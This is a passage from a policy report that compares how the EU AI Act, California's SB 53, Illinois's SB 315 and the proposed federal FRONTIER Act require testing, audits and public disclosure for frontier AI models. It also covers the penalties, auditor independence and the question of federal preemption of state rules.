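|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers must test the most powerful models, and EU officials can test them too | No duty to publish the results |
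| California's SB 53 | In force | No outside test required | Safety plans, and summaries of risk assessments for new models |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, with audits from 2028 | Independent audits of compliance | Summaries of the audits |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | Yearly audits, plus assessments of the largest developers at least every six months | Summaries and redacted reports |

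The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this category. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks, and to record the work. Article 92 lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, to investigate a systemic risk or when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it has complied. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

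The EU can thus legally have a model tested even if the developer objects, but the Act does not require anyone to publish the results. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety plan and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much they used outside evaluators. A developer that used none can say so and still comply. Developers may also redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity,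 public safety and national security.

From January 1, 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. Because these audits check compliance, they may involve much less testing of the model than the British institute carries out.

The FRONTIER Act would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) divides them into three groups, and each larger group also has the duties of the smaller ones:

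- Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new or substantially changed model, including its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety plan and a yearly outside audit of whether they followed it.
- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their plans and safeguards were adequate.

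Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. If a licensed organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could temporarily suspend the model.

Under the bill, licensed organizations would examine a company's plans, controls and systems, but a government evaluator would not have to test every new model. The Commerce Department's rules would set the minimum requirements for the organizations' work, so the number of hours anyone spent attacking a model could depend heavily on those rules.

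Developers would also choose and pay their own auditors. The bill bans financial interests between a company and its yearly compliance auditor, and forbids payments that depend on the result, but an auditor could still hope to be hired again. For the licensed organizations, the bill has two protections that resemble parts of the Gujarat reform. The Commerce Department could order another assessment to reproduce a finding, like a backcheck. It could also revoke the license of an organization that approved inadequate safeguards, unless the organization had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix.

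Among other federal bills, H.R. 9363 would make CAISI permanent and increase its funding. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, included provisions on both CAISI and independent verification organizations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary*.

A federal law could also weaken state rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Its sponsors aimed this clause at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state rules on these risks, while Amodei wants it to set a minimum that states can exceed. A single national rule would be simpler for developers, but states could not strengthen it if it were weak.

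Three members of Congress from each party introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Like H.R. 9363, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Lau and colleagues found it unclear what kind of AI legislation the new Democratic majorities would pursue.
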